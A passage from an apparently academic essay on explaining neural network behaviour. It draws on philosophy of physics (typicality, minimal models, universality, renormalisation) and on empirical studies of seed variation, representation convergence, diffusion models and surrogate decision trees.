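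Goldstein turns this into a general account of explanation. Let μ be a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of initial conditions, and let E be the set of initial conditions that do not lead to a given behaviour. The behaviour has an explanation if μ(E) is far below 1. The account uses μ only to determine which sets are negligible, so it makes no difference whether a set has size 1/2 or 3/4. The measure must also be natural, meaning that people could have agreed on it before they considered the behaviour.

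But counting microstates is not enough. If the molecules could not move at all, nearly all microstates would still be spread out, but a gas that began on the left would stay there. In *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, Frigg (2009) distinguishes three versions of the typicality explanation and rejects two because they leave out how the system moves. In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl (2012) try to supply the missing premise by arguing that most gases are epsilon-ergodic. This roughly means that, apart from a small set of exceptions, their paths wander through all the microstates available to them. Goldstein thinks physicists need much less. He argues that, with one region so much larger than all the others, the motion would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep a gas out of it for long.

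### How few exceptions

Crane and Wilhelm (2019), in *The Logic of Typicality*, give an exact definition. Let Γ be the set of all cases, τ a measure on it and ε a small positive number. A statement φ is typical if it holds throughout some measurable set X for which

τ(Γ∖X) / τ(Γ) < ε

Here Γ∖X is everything outside X. This means the exceptions to φ have a relative measure below ε. Crane and Wilhelm let ε depend on the context. It might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for physicists who study gases and 10⁻⁴ for biologists who study how cells pump sodium.

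If "p and q" is typical, then p and q are each typical, but Crane and Wilhelm point out that the converse fails. Suppose there are 100 networks and the permitted exception rate, ε, is 5%. Networks 1 to 4 lack property p and networks 5 to 8 lack property q. Each property has an exception rate of 4%, so each is typical, but the combination has an exception rate of 8%, so it is not. If the same four networks had lacked both properties, the combination would also have been typical, so the separate rates do not determine whether the combination is typical.

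Properties that are each typical may not be typical together. This is a practical problem for explanations of neural networks because these usually have several parts. Suppose that a mechanism has ten components and that each is missing from 4% of training runs. As many as 40% of runs could then lack at least one component, and about a third would if the components failed independently. Physicists can ignore the problem for a gas because exceptions to each typical property are so rare that billions of these properties taken together are still typical.

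The problem also disappears if the exceptions have measure exactly zero, because two sets of measure zero combined still have measure zero. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, therefore defines a strict notion of typicality, in which the exceptions have measure zero, and a looser one that allows them a very small positive measure. Gradient flow in the two-weight network is a strict case, because it never learns only when the starting weights are exact opposites, and these points form a line in the (w₁, w₂) plane, which has no area.

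In practice, a run that starts very close to the line may not have learned the task when training stops. The exceptions then fill a thin strip around the line, and the strip, unlike the line, has an area. While the weights are small, gradient flow multiplies their sum by about 400 in each unit of time, so each extra unit of training time makes the strip roughly 400 times narrower. Learning the task is still typical in the looser sense, and here the theory also gives how large the set of exceptions is.

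### Typicality and covering laws

Wilhelm (2019), in *Typical*, proposes a general theory of these explanations, which Hubert (2021), in *Reviving Frequentism*, describes as connecting them with Hempel's deductive-nomological model. In outline, a claim about what is typical takes the place of the law:

Typically, members of Γ have property P.
This case is a member of Γ.
Therefore (with rare exceptions) this case has property P.

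The premises do not entail the conclusion, so this looks like Hempel's statistical explanation of why Jones recovered after taking penicillin, but Wilhelm argues that typicality is not probability. The gas example also differs from the penicillin example because physicists derive the typicality claim from a theory of what gases consist of, whereas doctors learn the recovery rate by counting patients. The explanation of the two-weight network is like the physicists' in this respect. The mechanism for modular multiplication that appeared in about 80% of seeds is more like the penicillin example. It also has too many exceptions, about a fifth of seeds, to be called typical.

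A claim about nearly all networks supports a conclusion about a particular network only with a further inference. In *The Typical Principle* (2025), Wilhelm defends a rule for making it, that people should believe whatever is typically true given their evidence. Someone who knows only that a network came from a certain training program may expect it to behave like nearly all the others, but someone who has seen its loss jump halfway through training has to ask what is typical of runs in which that happens.

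One can also count the typicality claim as a law with rare exceptions. Most laws with exceptions hold only if other things are equal, and fail when something outside interferes. But the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the gas will spread, could fail even in an isolated box, if the molecules started in one of the rare arrangements that don't lead to spreading. The philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn calls laws like this *minutis rectis* laws, meaning that they hold when the small details are right.

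If a neural network fails to train because somebody set the learning rate too high, the failure is outside the scope of a law about properly configured runs. But if a run fails only because of its seed, while others with the same settings succeed, it is an exception to the law, so people need to know how common such failures are.

### Who chooses the measure

Any claim about nearly all cases depends on a measure, and with a suitable measure almost anything could count as typical. Physicists normally use the volume of the space of microstates. Werndl objects that this choice must be justified, not merely postulated. Like Goldstein, she requires the measure to be invariant, so that a set of states stays the same size as the system evolves. Such a measure need not be uniform. For the rule x → 4x(1 − x) on the numbers from 0 to 1, the standard invariant measure gives the interval from 0.9 to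 1 about 20% of the total, twice its share of the length. Werndl also ties the measure to the probability distribution from which the initial states come. She proves that the standard measures meet her requirements, and that any others that meet them agree about what is typical.

Hubert notes that a measure agrees with the standard one about what is typical if it is absolutely continuous with respect to it, meaning that it gives size zero to every set that has size zero on the standard measure. The choice among such measures therefore doesn't matter for strict typicality, but it can still matter for the looser kind. For example, a measure spread evenly over only those microstates with every molecule on the left is absolutely continuous, but on that measure no gas begins spread out.

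Training does not preserve volume, so invariance does not help with neural networks. Suppose a single parameter θ has loss ½sθ² and a learning rate that halves θ at each step. Values that start between −1 and 1 lie between −½ and ½ after one step, and between −¼ and ¼ after two. The only invariant measure of total size 1 puts everything at θ = 0, where training ends, so it is useless for comparing starting points.

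In another respect networks are easier than gases, because the training program specifies the distribution from which it draws the starting weights. The programmer chose that distribution before seeing how the network would behave, which seems to meet Goldstein's demand for naturalness as well as anything in physics does. It also means that a typicality claim holds only for a particular way of choosing the weights.

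In the two-weight network, whether a balanced solution is typical depends on the distribution of initial weights. Drawing both weights uniformly from between −0.01 and 0.01 typically leads to a balanced solution. If they are drawn from between −3 and 3, the conservation law for w₁² − w₂² implies that only about 28% of runs end with weights within 10% of each other, although runs still typically learn the task. If both weights start at exactly zero, every run fails, because that point lies on the line of exceptions.

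### Which networks, and how many

The set Γ must be chosen as carefully as the measure. Suppose someone claims that nearly all transformers of a certain size have some property. If Γ contains every possible setting of the parameters, nearly all its members compute nothing useful, and every trained network is a rare exception. If Γ contains only the settings that fit the training data, comparing them by volume would repeat the mistake that Frigg found in some explanations of the gas, because nothing guarantees that gradient descent reaches different solutions in proportion to their volume.

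A cleaner choice is the set of all runs of one training program, with only the seed varying. The set and the measure are then well defined, and anyone with enough computing power can sample from them. But the result covers only one architecture, one dataset and one group of settings. A target class such as "language models" is much wider and has no obvious measure. For instance, developers have made thousands of modified copies of Meta's Llama models, and it is unclear whether to count them as thousands of networks or as one.

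Even for a single training program, sampling can only put a limit on the exceptions. Suppose that a researcher trains 100 networks with different seeds and that all of them have the property. If the true rate of exceptions were 3%, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 100 runs show no exceptions, the true exception rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. With ten seeds, it could be as high as 26%. Lowering this bound to the 10⁻⁴ that Crane and Wilhelm suggest for cells would take about 30,000 runs without an exception, and no feasible number of runs could establish an exception rate as low as that of a gas.

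This inference itself relies on typicality. If 3% of seeds were exceptions, about 95% of possible samples of 100 seeds would contain at least one, so a sample with none would be atypical. In *Typicality First*, Wilhelm (2025) similarly interprets the law of large numbers as the statement that an event's probability typically approximates how often it occurs.

### A hundred BERTs

An early experiment showed how misleading one network can be. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before, 100 times. Each time, they trained it further to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

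The 100 networks behaved almost identically on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Each scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 networks were right on the same 6,526 and wrong on the same 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test that catches networks relying on shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words, which gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object exchanged in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across networks, with an average of 19%. Every network did badly on passive sentences, scoring at most 4% on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the first does not imply the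 second.

Whether a network is typical depends on the property. Within one set of 100 runs, it was typical to score about 84% on ordinary examples and to fail on passives, but success on examples that exchanged subject and object varied too much for any level to be typical. Someone who had studied a single run could not have told which of its properties were shared. The shared properties may be partly due to all 100 networks starting from the same pre-trained network, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that networks with separate pre-training would vary even more.

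Later work found some order in the variation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues divided the networks into those that did relatively well on the overlap examples and those that failed badly. The better group used syntax, while the other treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. Dividing the networks by the loss alone gave almost the same groups, which lay in separate basins (regions of low loss with higher loss between them). A single exemplar could therefore not have represented all the networks, but one from each basin might have done so quite well.

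Differences between seeds can also look larger than they are, because any finite test set favours some runs by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences, using two sizes of BERT fine-tuned 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate on the test set was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller network and 2.24 for the larger. After correction for the test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. Nearly all the variation in the smaller network was luck, while most of the variation in the larger one was real. A researcher who studied only the smaller network and concluded that seeds hardly matter would have been wrong about the larger one.

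### Fifty training runs from scratch

BERT is now a historical model, and fine-tuning is only the last part of training. Repeating all of pre-training is a better test of what is typical across seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues did this in *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten complete runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same code, settings and collection of text. The seed determined the starting weights and how the text was split into batches.

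Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across the seeds of each model size, except in two of the fifty runs. Both were at the largest size, 410 million parameters, where seeds 3 and 4 had sudden jumps in their loss and ended with clearly worse scores. These are *minutis rectis* exceptions, since the two runs differed from the others at that size only in their seed. Two unstable runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the sample is too small to establish that stable training is typical at this size, although it may be typical at the smaller sizes.

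Individual answers varied much more between seeds than average scores did. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that κ settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions, where two networks answering at random would agree a quarter of the time, this means that two seeds give the same answer to roughly 62% of questions. An explanation of why a Pythia model of a given size reaches a certain accuracy could therefore apply to nearly every seed, but an explanation of why one seed chose a particular answer would often fail for another seed.

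Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the networks' activations. These could recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech, about equally well whatever the seed, and it appeared at about the same stage of training. The fifty runs are therefore good evidence that what the networks represent is fairly typical. But van der Wal and colleagues did not compare circuits between seeds, so the results leave open whether the networks compute with this information in the same way.

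The runs cover several sizes, so they are also relevant to the argument about mice. The curves that track linguistic information during training had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between sizes, but any two curves that rise from nothing and then level off will correlate strongly. In a harder test, Van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model that sorted the stages of training into five states according to properties of the weights. They fitted it to smaller networks and then applied it to the 410-million-parameter runs. When the smaller networks had 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, a regression on the number of checkpoints in each state accounted for at least 96% of the variation in final accuracy.

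A regression can fit well fairly easily with only five counts, ten runs and two large outliers. This one also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps before its predictions were reliable. Still, the same procedure accounted for only 18% of the variation when the smaller networks had 14 million parameters. For this one purpose, a network with 31 million parameters was a usable example of a network thirteen times its size. Nobody could have known that 31 million parameters were enough and 14 million too few without training the larger networks.

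## Minimal models and universality classes

Nobody would have needed to train the larger Pythia networks to check the smaller ones against them if somebody had proved that the difference in size doesn't matter. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some models in physics and biology explain things because of demonstrations of this kind. Their argument has three steps:

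1. Some models explain a pattern, namely why many systems that differ in their details behave alike on a large scale.
2. Such a model has a few features in common with the real systems, but these do not account for its power to explain. One can still ask why those features are enough, and why such different systems all have them.
3. What explains the pattern is therefore a demonstration that the remaining details make no difference to it.

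A minimal model, in this sense, can be a caricature of the real systems, provided the demonstration covers the ways it differs from them. Batterman and Rice reject mechanistic accounts and other "common features accounts", on which a model explains by accurately representing whatever matters in its target. The systems that share the large-scale behaviour form a universality class, which also includes the model.

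On their view, a full explanation answers three questions. Why are the common features necessary for the behaviour? Why are the other details irrelevant? And why do such different systems share these features?

### A gas on a grid

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, in which each particle moves one step at a time to one of six neighbouring points on a grid. When particles collide and their momenta add up to zero, as in a head-on collision, they all turn by 60°. Real water molecules attract each other, spin, and move at any speed in any direction.

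Averaged over thousands of particles and many steps, the lattice gas nevertheless flows very much like a real fluid. In a channel whose walls are at a distance h from the centre line, both have the same parabolic profile of speed:

v(y) = v_max(1 − y²/h²)

Halfway from the centre to the wall, the fluid moves at 75% of its top speed. Engineers derive this profile from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids without representing molecules.

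The lattice gas shares three features with ordinary fluids. Particles affect only their neighbours (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and no direction is special on a large scale (symmetry). An earlier lattice gas, whose particles moved in four directions on a square grid, had the first two features but not the third. Its flow depended on the angle between the current and the grid, so it did not behave like water. The shape of the grid is therefore irrelevant only if the grid is symmetric enough.

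### Discarding detail step by step

Batterman and Rice's demonstration of irrelevance uses the renormalisation group, a method that physicists developed to study phase transitions. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, describes a simple version for a magnet, modelled as a lattice of spins that each point up or down. Physicists group the spins into blocks of four, replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of them do, and shrink the lattice back to its original spacing, then repeat the procedure on the new lattice.

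Each repetition changes the numbers that describe how strongly the spins affect each other. Some grow, and others, which physicists call irrelevant, shrink towards zero. A fixed point is a description that another repetition leaves unchanged, and systems that reach the same fixed point belong to the same universality class.

A single row of spins is simple enough to work out exactly. Let t be the correlation between neighbouring spins, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If one removes every second spin, the correlation between the new neighbours is

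t′ = t²

In a row that starts at t = 0.9, t falls to 0.81, then 0.66, and reaches 0.03 after five steps. In a row that starts at 0.5, it gets close to zero even sooner. Every row with t below 1 ends at the fixed point t = 0, where distant spins are independent of each other. This explains why a row can't stay magnetised by itself above absolute zero, however strong the link between neighbours.

In three dimensions, near the critical temperature at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the difference in their densities shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance from that temperature. In magnets with one preferred axis, the magnetisation disappears with the same exponent. These fluids and magnets have little in common at the level of molecules, but their descriptions flow to the same fixed point.

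### Sons and daughters

The other example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 40 males and 60 females have 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has three offspring and the average female has two. Parents who tend to have sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce.

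Sons and daughters may differ in cost. Let M and F be the numbers of males and females, N the number of their offspring, and C_M and C_F the resources that parents spend on a son and on a daughter. Selection stops favouring either sex when both give the same return for what they cost:

(N/M)/C_M = (N/F)/C_F, so M/F = C_F/C_M

If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, there will be equal numbers of each. If a son takes twice the resources of a daughter, there will be one son for every two daughters.

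The derivation also shows why many biological details are irrelevant. For example, if four of the 40 males father all 120 offspring, the average male still has three. But the derivation assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete mainly with each other, and W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that a mother then does better with only a few sons. None of this requires renormalisation, and Povich remarks that Batterman and Rice do not say which mathematical method would replace it in biology.

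### Does the model explain anything?

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections:

- The lattice gas and water belong to the same universality class. If shared membership is why the lattice gas explains the behaviour of water, then water should equally explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, and no scientist thinks that.
- Flowing to the same fixed point is itself something the systems have in common, so the proposal is a common features account after all.
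- An explanation that appeals to a symmetry is not defective because it leaves the symmetry itself unexplained.

McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, answers the first objection by pointing out that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern, whereas Lange writes as if they wanted to explain water. On McKenna's reading, the lattice gas does not explain water or anything else by itself. The explanation is the procedure that puts the lattice gas and water in one class, and it treats them alike. McKenna answers the third objection similarly. Until someone has explained why the pattern is so robust, the resemblance between the lattice gas and water might be a coincidence, and nobody is justified in using one to explain the other.

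On the second objection, McKenna grants that a shared fixed point is in some sense a common feature. But on a common features account, a model explains because it is accurate, and a shared fixed point does not specify what the model has to represent accurately.

The reply to the first objection is convincing, but it gives the minimal model a smaller role than its name suggests. The model is simply a member of the class that is easy to calculate with. For a toy model of neural networks, the explanation would also lie in the demonstration, so a toy model without one would not explain their behaviour in this way.

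Povich doubts that renormalisation answers the three questions at all. In his view, it shows that certain details are irrelevant but not why. He compares this to knowing that the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, without knowing why. Renormalisation also does not explain why water has the symmetry and liquid crystals lack it. Explaining that requires looking at the molecules, which in liquid crystals are often rod-shaped.

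He also thinks that an explanation doesn't need to answer these questions. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. We can explain this without knowing why colour makes no difference to rolling, or why apples and bowling balls are both round. If we had to explain every common feature first, the explanations would never end. On Povich's alternative, a model explains a behaviour by representing what it depends on, causally or otherwise, so that people can work out what would have happened if things had been different. Renormalisation is then a way to discover what the behaviour depends on.

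The rolling example partly counts against him, though. For a ball of mass m, radius r and moment of inertia I on a slope of angle θ, the acceleration is

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/(mr²))

A uniform solid ball has moment of inertia I = (2/5)mr², so m and r cancel and its acceleration is a = (5/7)g sin θ. The algebra shows that mass and size don't affect the acceleration, and why. A thin hollow ball accelerates more slowly, at (3/5)g sin θ. Solid and hollow balls therefore belong to the same class when the question is whether they roll, but not when it is how fast.

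Philosophers also disagree about whether these explanations are causal. Alexander Reutlinger argues that they are not, because a renormalisation step leads from one mathematical description to another and is not an event in time. Sullivan, in *Universality Caused*, replies that each step gives a coarser description of the same physical process, and that a coarse description can still describe causes. When a plane accelerates for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin drifts forwards, and so would a hydrogen balloon. An explanation that covers both balloons omits which gas is inside but still cites a cause, the pressure gradient in the cabin. Sullivan aims to shift the burden of proof to those who deny that renormalisation explanations are causal. The dispute matters little for testing a claim about networks, since an experimenter can change a supposedly relevant feature and see whether the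 behaviour changes, as physicists did when they replaced the square grid.

### Two neighbouring ideas

People can rely on a minimal model even when it barely resembles its target, as with the lattice gas and water, because they know that the differences don't matter. An exemplar has to resemble the cases researchers extend it to, and they have to check the resemblance each time. Universality also differs from typicality, which allows exceptions that meet every stated condition, like the two unstable Pythia runs. A fluid outside the universality class, such as a liquid crystal, breaks one of the conditions.

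Scientists often use a universality class before anyone has explained it. Rice (2020), in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, defends this practice with the Eden growth model. The model starts with one occupied site on a lattice, and at each step a randomly chosen empty site next to the cluster becomes occupied. Scientists have applied it to epidemics, forest fires and the growth of cities, although it misrepresents nearly everything real cells do. Rice argues that scientists can be justified in using such a model because it belongs to the same universality class as the system they are studying, even if no one can explain why the class exists.

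Researchers still have to show that a system belongs to a universality class. The Eden model provides a sharp numerical test, since the edge of a flat cluster roughens in proportion to the cube root of time. Physicists have found the same exponent in the edge of slowly burning paper.

### Wide networks with random weights

For networks that have not yet been trained, there is a proof of irrelevance. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output

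f(x) = (v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ)/√n

where hᵢ is the activity of neuron i on input x and vᵢ is its output weight. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that, as n grows, the distribution of f(x) over random choices of the weights approaches a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. This follows from the central limit theorem, under these conditions:

- The program draws the incoming weights and bias of each neuron from the same distribution, independently of the other neurons.
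- It draws the output weights independently of these and of each other, from one distribution with mean zero and finite variance.
- The average of hᵢ² is finite.

Later proofs extend the result to several layers, provided that every hidden layer becomes wide while the number of layers stays fixed and the nonlinear function φ does not grow too fast.

The output weights could be +1 or −1 with equal probability, or they could be Gaussian with the same variance. The choice matters less as the number of neurons n grows, which can be seen from the excess kurtosis of f(x), a measure of how much heavier its tails are than a Gaussian's. Suppose that φ sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and that each neuron's total has a standard Gaussian distribution. The excess kurtosis is then 3/n for the ±1 weights and 15/n for the Gaussian weights. With ten neurons the values are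 0.3 and 1.5, but with a thousand they are 0.003 and 0.015, both very close to the Gaussian value of zero.

This is a simple renormalisation argument. Doubling the width is the same as adding the outputs of two independent networks and dividing the sum by √2. Each doubling preserves the variance and halves the excess kurtosis, and repeated doubling moves the output distribution towards a Gaussian, which is the fixed point of this operation.

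The distribution of the incoming weights does not affect whether the output is Gaussian, but it can affect the variance of f(x) and how strongly the outputs for two different inputs correlate.

The proof also shows which networks fall outside the class. If the output weights come from a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite, the sum never becomes Gaussian. It approaches another Cauchy distribution, a different fixed point, when divided by n instead of √n. The weights must also be independent, but training makes them dependent because it adjusts them all together to fit the same data. The central limit theorem alone is not enough to explain how very wide networks behave during training.

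Batterman and Rice's first two questions have clear answers here. The answer to the third, why such different networks all have independent weights with finite variance, is just that programmers write the code that way. Lange seems to be right that the explanation is no worse without that answer.

### Do representations converge?

Researchers have mostly observed that trained networks are similar, without proving that any of their differences are irrelevant. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between inputs in increasingly similar ways. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, the universality class is very broad, since it includes networks with different designs and tasks, trained on either images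 or text.

Their evidence depends on how one measures similarity. The main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, it counted the overlap between the picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Other measures compare the representations as a whole. One of these, CKA, is based on the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

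*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks can look more alike by chance. The first is width. If two networks represent n inputs with d numbers each, CKA gives them a positive score even when their representations are unrelated, and this score grows with d/n. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers that could match by chance, compared with 100 for two 10-layer networks.

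To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole analysis many times. They took a high score from the shuffled data as the threshold τ, usually one that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and rescaled the real score s:

s_cal = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. They applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

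Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a picture of a car may be the only other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more pictures. With 1,024 pictures, the overlap between one vision model and one language model was 0.135, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million, it was 0.008, which is still far above chance but means the two models had few neighbours in common. The vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car. The overlap did not drop like this for pairs of models both trained on pictures, or both on text.

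In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the agreement is only local. For each model in a pair, they linked all the inputs into a single network by the shortest possible set of connections, then counted the connections that the two models shared. This overlap also tended to rise with the models' capability after correction. When the lengths of the connections had to match too, the trend flattened. Their results and those of Gröger and colleagues both indicate that the models share relations between inputs much more than exact distances.

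It is also unclear whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues found that, in the original test, it levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, although image and text models remain much less similar to each other than two models of the same kind.

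Some of the similarity may be unrelated to reality. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones had only 0.612. The inflation from width cannot easily explain the difference, since training does not change a network's width. A possible reason is that, as a random layer gets wider, the average of hᵢ(x)hᵢ(x′) over its neurons approaches a value that depends on the design and the distribution of the weights, but not on the seed. The same pairs of inputs will therefore have similar representations in two wide untrained networks of similar design.

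Experiments that intervene on a network give better evidence that a shared representation matters. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes how to find, for each word, the direction in a network's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly lined up these directions in language models with those in vision models. The researchers then rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to the activations for one part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. The second model then named a different object in that part of the image. This result is unlikely to be an artefact of a similarity score. But the second model had also learned from text, so the two networks were not as different as the hypothesis requires.

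None of these results shows which differences between networks are irrelevant. Huh and colleagues hypothesize that several pressures push networks towards the same representation. In physics, members of a universality class share a number that physicists can measure to several digits. An overlap of 0.135 that depends on the number of pictures included is much weaker grounds for putting two networks in the same class.

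### The same noise, the same picture

Diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing random noise, agree more exactly. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that models with different architectures and training procedures produce nearly identical images if they learned from the same dataset, start from the same noise and remove it by a deterministic procedure. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports the same for models trained independently on small photographs. It also reports very similar images across several versions of Stable Diffusion, a large commercial model, though this is weaker evidence if some versions began as copies of others.

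Part of the reason is known. Training rewards a diffusion model for guessing the clean image behind a noisy one, with the squared error as its loss. The best possible guess is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. This average depends on the data and not on the network. Suppose that each "image" is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. The best guess from a noisy value x is then

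D(x) = tanh(x/σ²)

The deterministic procedure follows these guesses as σ falls to zero, taking every positive starting value to +1 and every negative one to −1. Any two perfectly trained models will therefore turn the same noise into the same image, whatever their architecture.

In practice the data are a finite set of training images, and a model that made the best possible guess for that set would only reproduce images from it. Useful diffusion models produce new images, so they must depart from the best guess. The argument above does not explain why they all depart from it in much the same way, so it does not completely demonstrate irrelevance.

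Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli have proposed an answer for convolutional networks, which process every part of an image by the same local rule. They worked out the best guess a model could make if it saw only a small patch at a time and treated all positions alike. The resulting formula involves no training, yet it closely predicts the images that small trained networks produce from given noise. It does less well for networks with attention. Its two assumptions, locality and a symmetry, closely resemble two of the features that the lattice gas shares with water.

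### Irrelevance in a trained network

The network with two weights and a correct product of 6 is simple enough for a full demonstration. Under gradient flow, the error e = w₁w₂ − 6 changes at the rate

de/dt = −(w₁² + w₂²)e

Training conserves w₁² − w₂², and the sum w₁² + w₂² is never smaller than the absolute value of that difference. If the difference is 5, the error falls by a factor of at least e⁵, or about 150, in each unit of time. The initial error is therefore irrelevant in the physicists' sense, because its effect dies away, while the initial difference of squares persists. All the networks that start with a nonzero difference belong to one universality class if we classify them by the function they learn, but to many if we classify them by their final weights.

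A similar demonstration for realistic networks would first have to define a measurable behaviour and specify the differences that supposedly don't affect it, such as the seed, width or optimizer. The central step would be to show that the effect of these differences shrinks as training continues or as the networks grow, and how fast. This is hard for a transformer mainly because training keeps creating new dependence between the weights, so the averaging that works for random networks may fail.

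Without a proof, researchers can still test whether the difference between two network designs shrinks as width grows. They could train networks of both designs at widths n, 2n, 4n and 8n, and measure the difference in behaviour at each width, averaged over many seeds. If the difference halves with every doubling, the choice of design is probably irrelevant in the limit, but if it levels off above zero, the design matters. Such an experiment covers only the design differences that researchers chose to vary, and its results extend to a width of 64n only if no new effects appear between 8n and 64n.

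Simon and colleagues compare the universal phenomena of deep learning to critical phenomena in physics and to renormalisation. They also write that universal behaviours "clarify which phenomena call for explanation". This claim is more modest and fits the evidence better. Physicists had measured matching exponents in fluids and magnets for years before renormalisation explained them in the early 1970s.

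## Simple surrogates fitted to a trained network

People who only want to know how one network behaves can fit a simpler model to it and measure how often the two agree. This is easier than proving which details of a trained transformer are irrelevant, which nobody can yet do.

### Extracting a tree

To make a surrogate, a researcher chooses a form that people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs. The researcher then runs the network on many inputs, adjusts the simple model to give similar outputs, and compares the two on inputs not used in the fitting. The share of these inputs on which they agree measures the surrogate's faithfulness, which papers on surrogates usually call fidelity. Fidelity doesn't depend on the correct answers, so a good surrogate reproduces the network's mistakes too.

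In a well-known medical example, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses the records of 578 patients and a random forest that predicted which of them were at high risk of type 2 diabetes. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and is almost as hard to read as a neural network. The paper's method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on neural networks.

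A decision tree sorts patients into branches by questions such as "over 50?", and with so few patients the lower branches soon run out of data. Bastani and colleagues therefore estimated how the patients' characteristics were distributed and generated artificial patients for each branch, 1,000 at a time. They ran the forest on these patients and chose the question that best separated its high-risk predictions from its low-risk ones. The resulting trees matched the forest more closely than trees of the same size from two older methods. For neural networks on three other medical datasets, the trees' agreement with the network ranged from 0.84 to 0.997 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. The diabetes forest itself scored only 0.24 on that scale against the patients' real outcomes, so even a perfect copy of it would have predicted diabetes poorly.

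Bastani and colleagues then gave 46 graduate students a tree with 31 nodes and a shorter rule list, both fitted to the forest, and asked questions about each. The students did better with the tree. On a question about patients who took arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the list. For four of the questions, the researchers also worked out the forest's answer. The tree matched it on all four and the rule list on three.

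Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree also classified those with a fungal nail infection as low-risk. A physician knew of no medical link but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on lowering their risk. The same pattern was present in the forest and in the data.

### Equally good surrogates

Páez uses this tree to ask what kind of simplification a surrogate is. Scientists make Galilean idealisations for convenience and hope to remove them later, as when a physicist ignores air resistance. A surrogate is not a Galilean idealisation, because restoring all the missing detail would just produce the original model.

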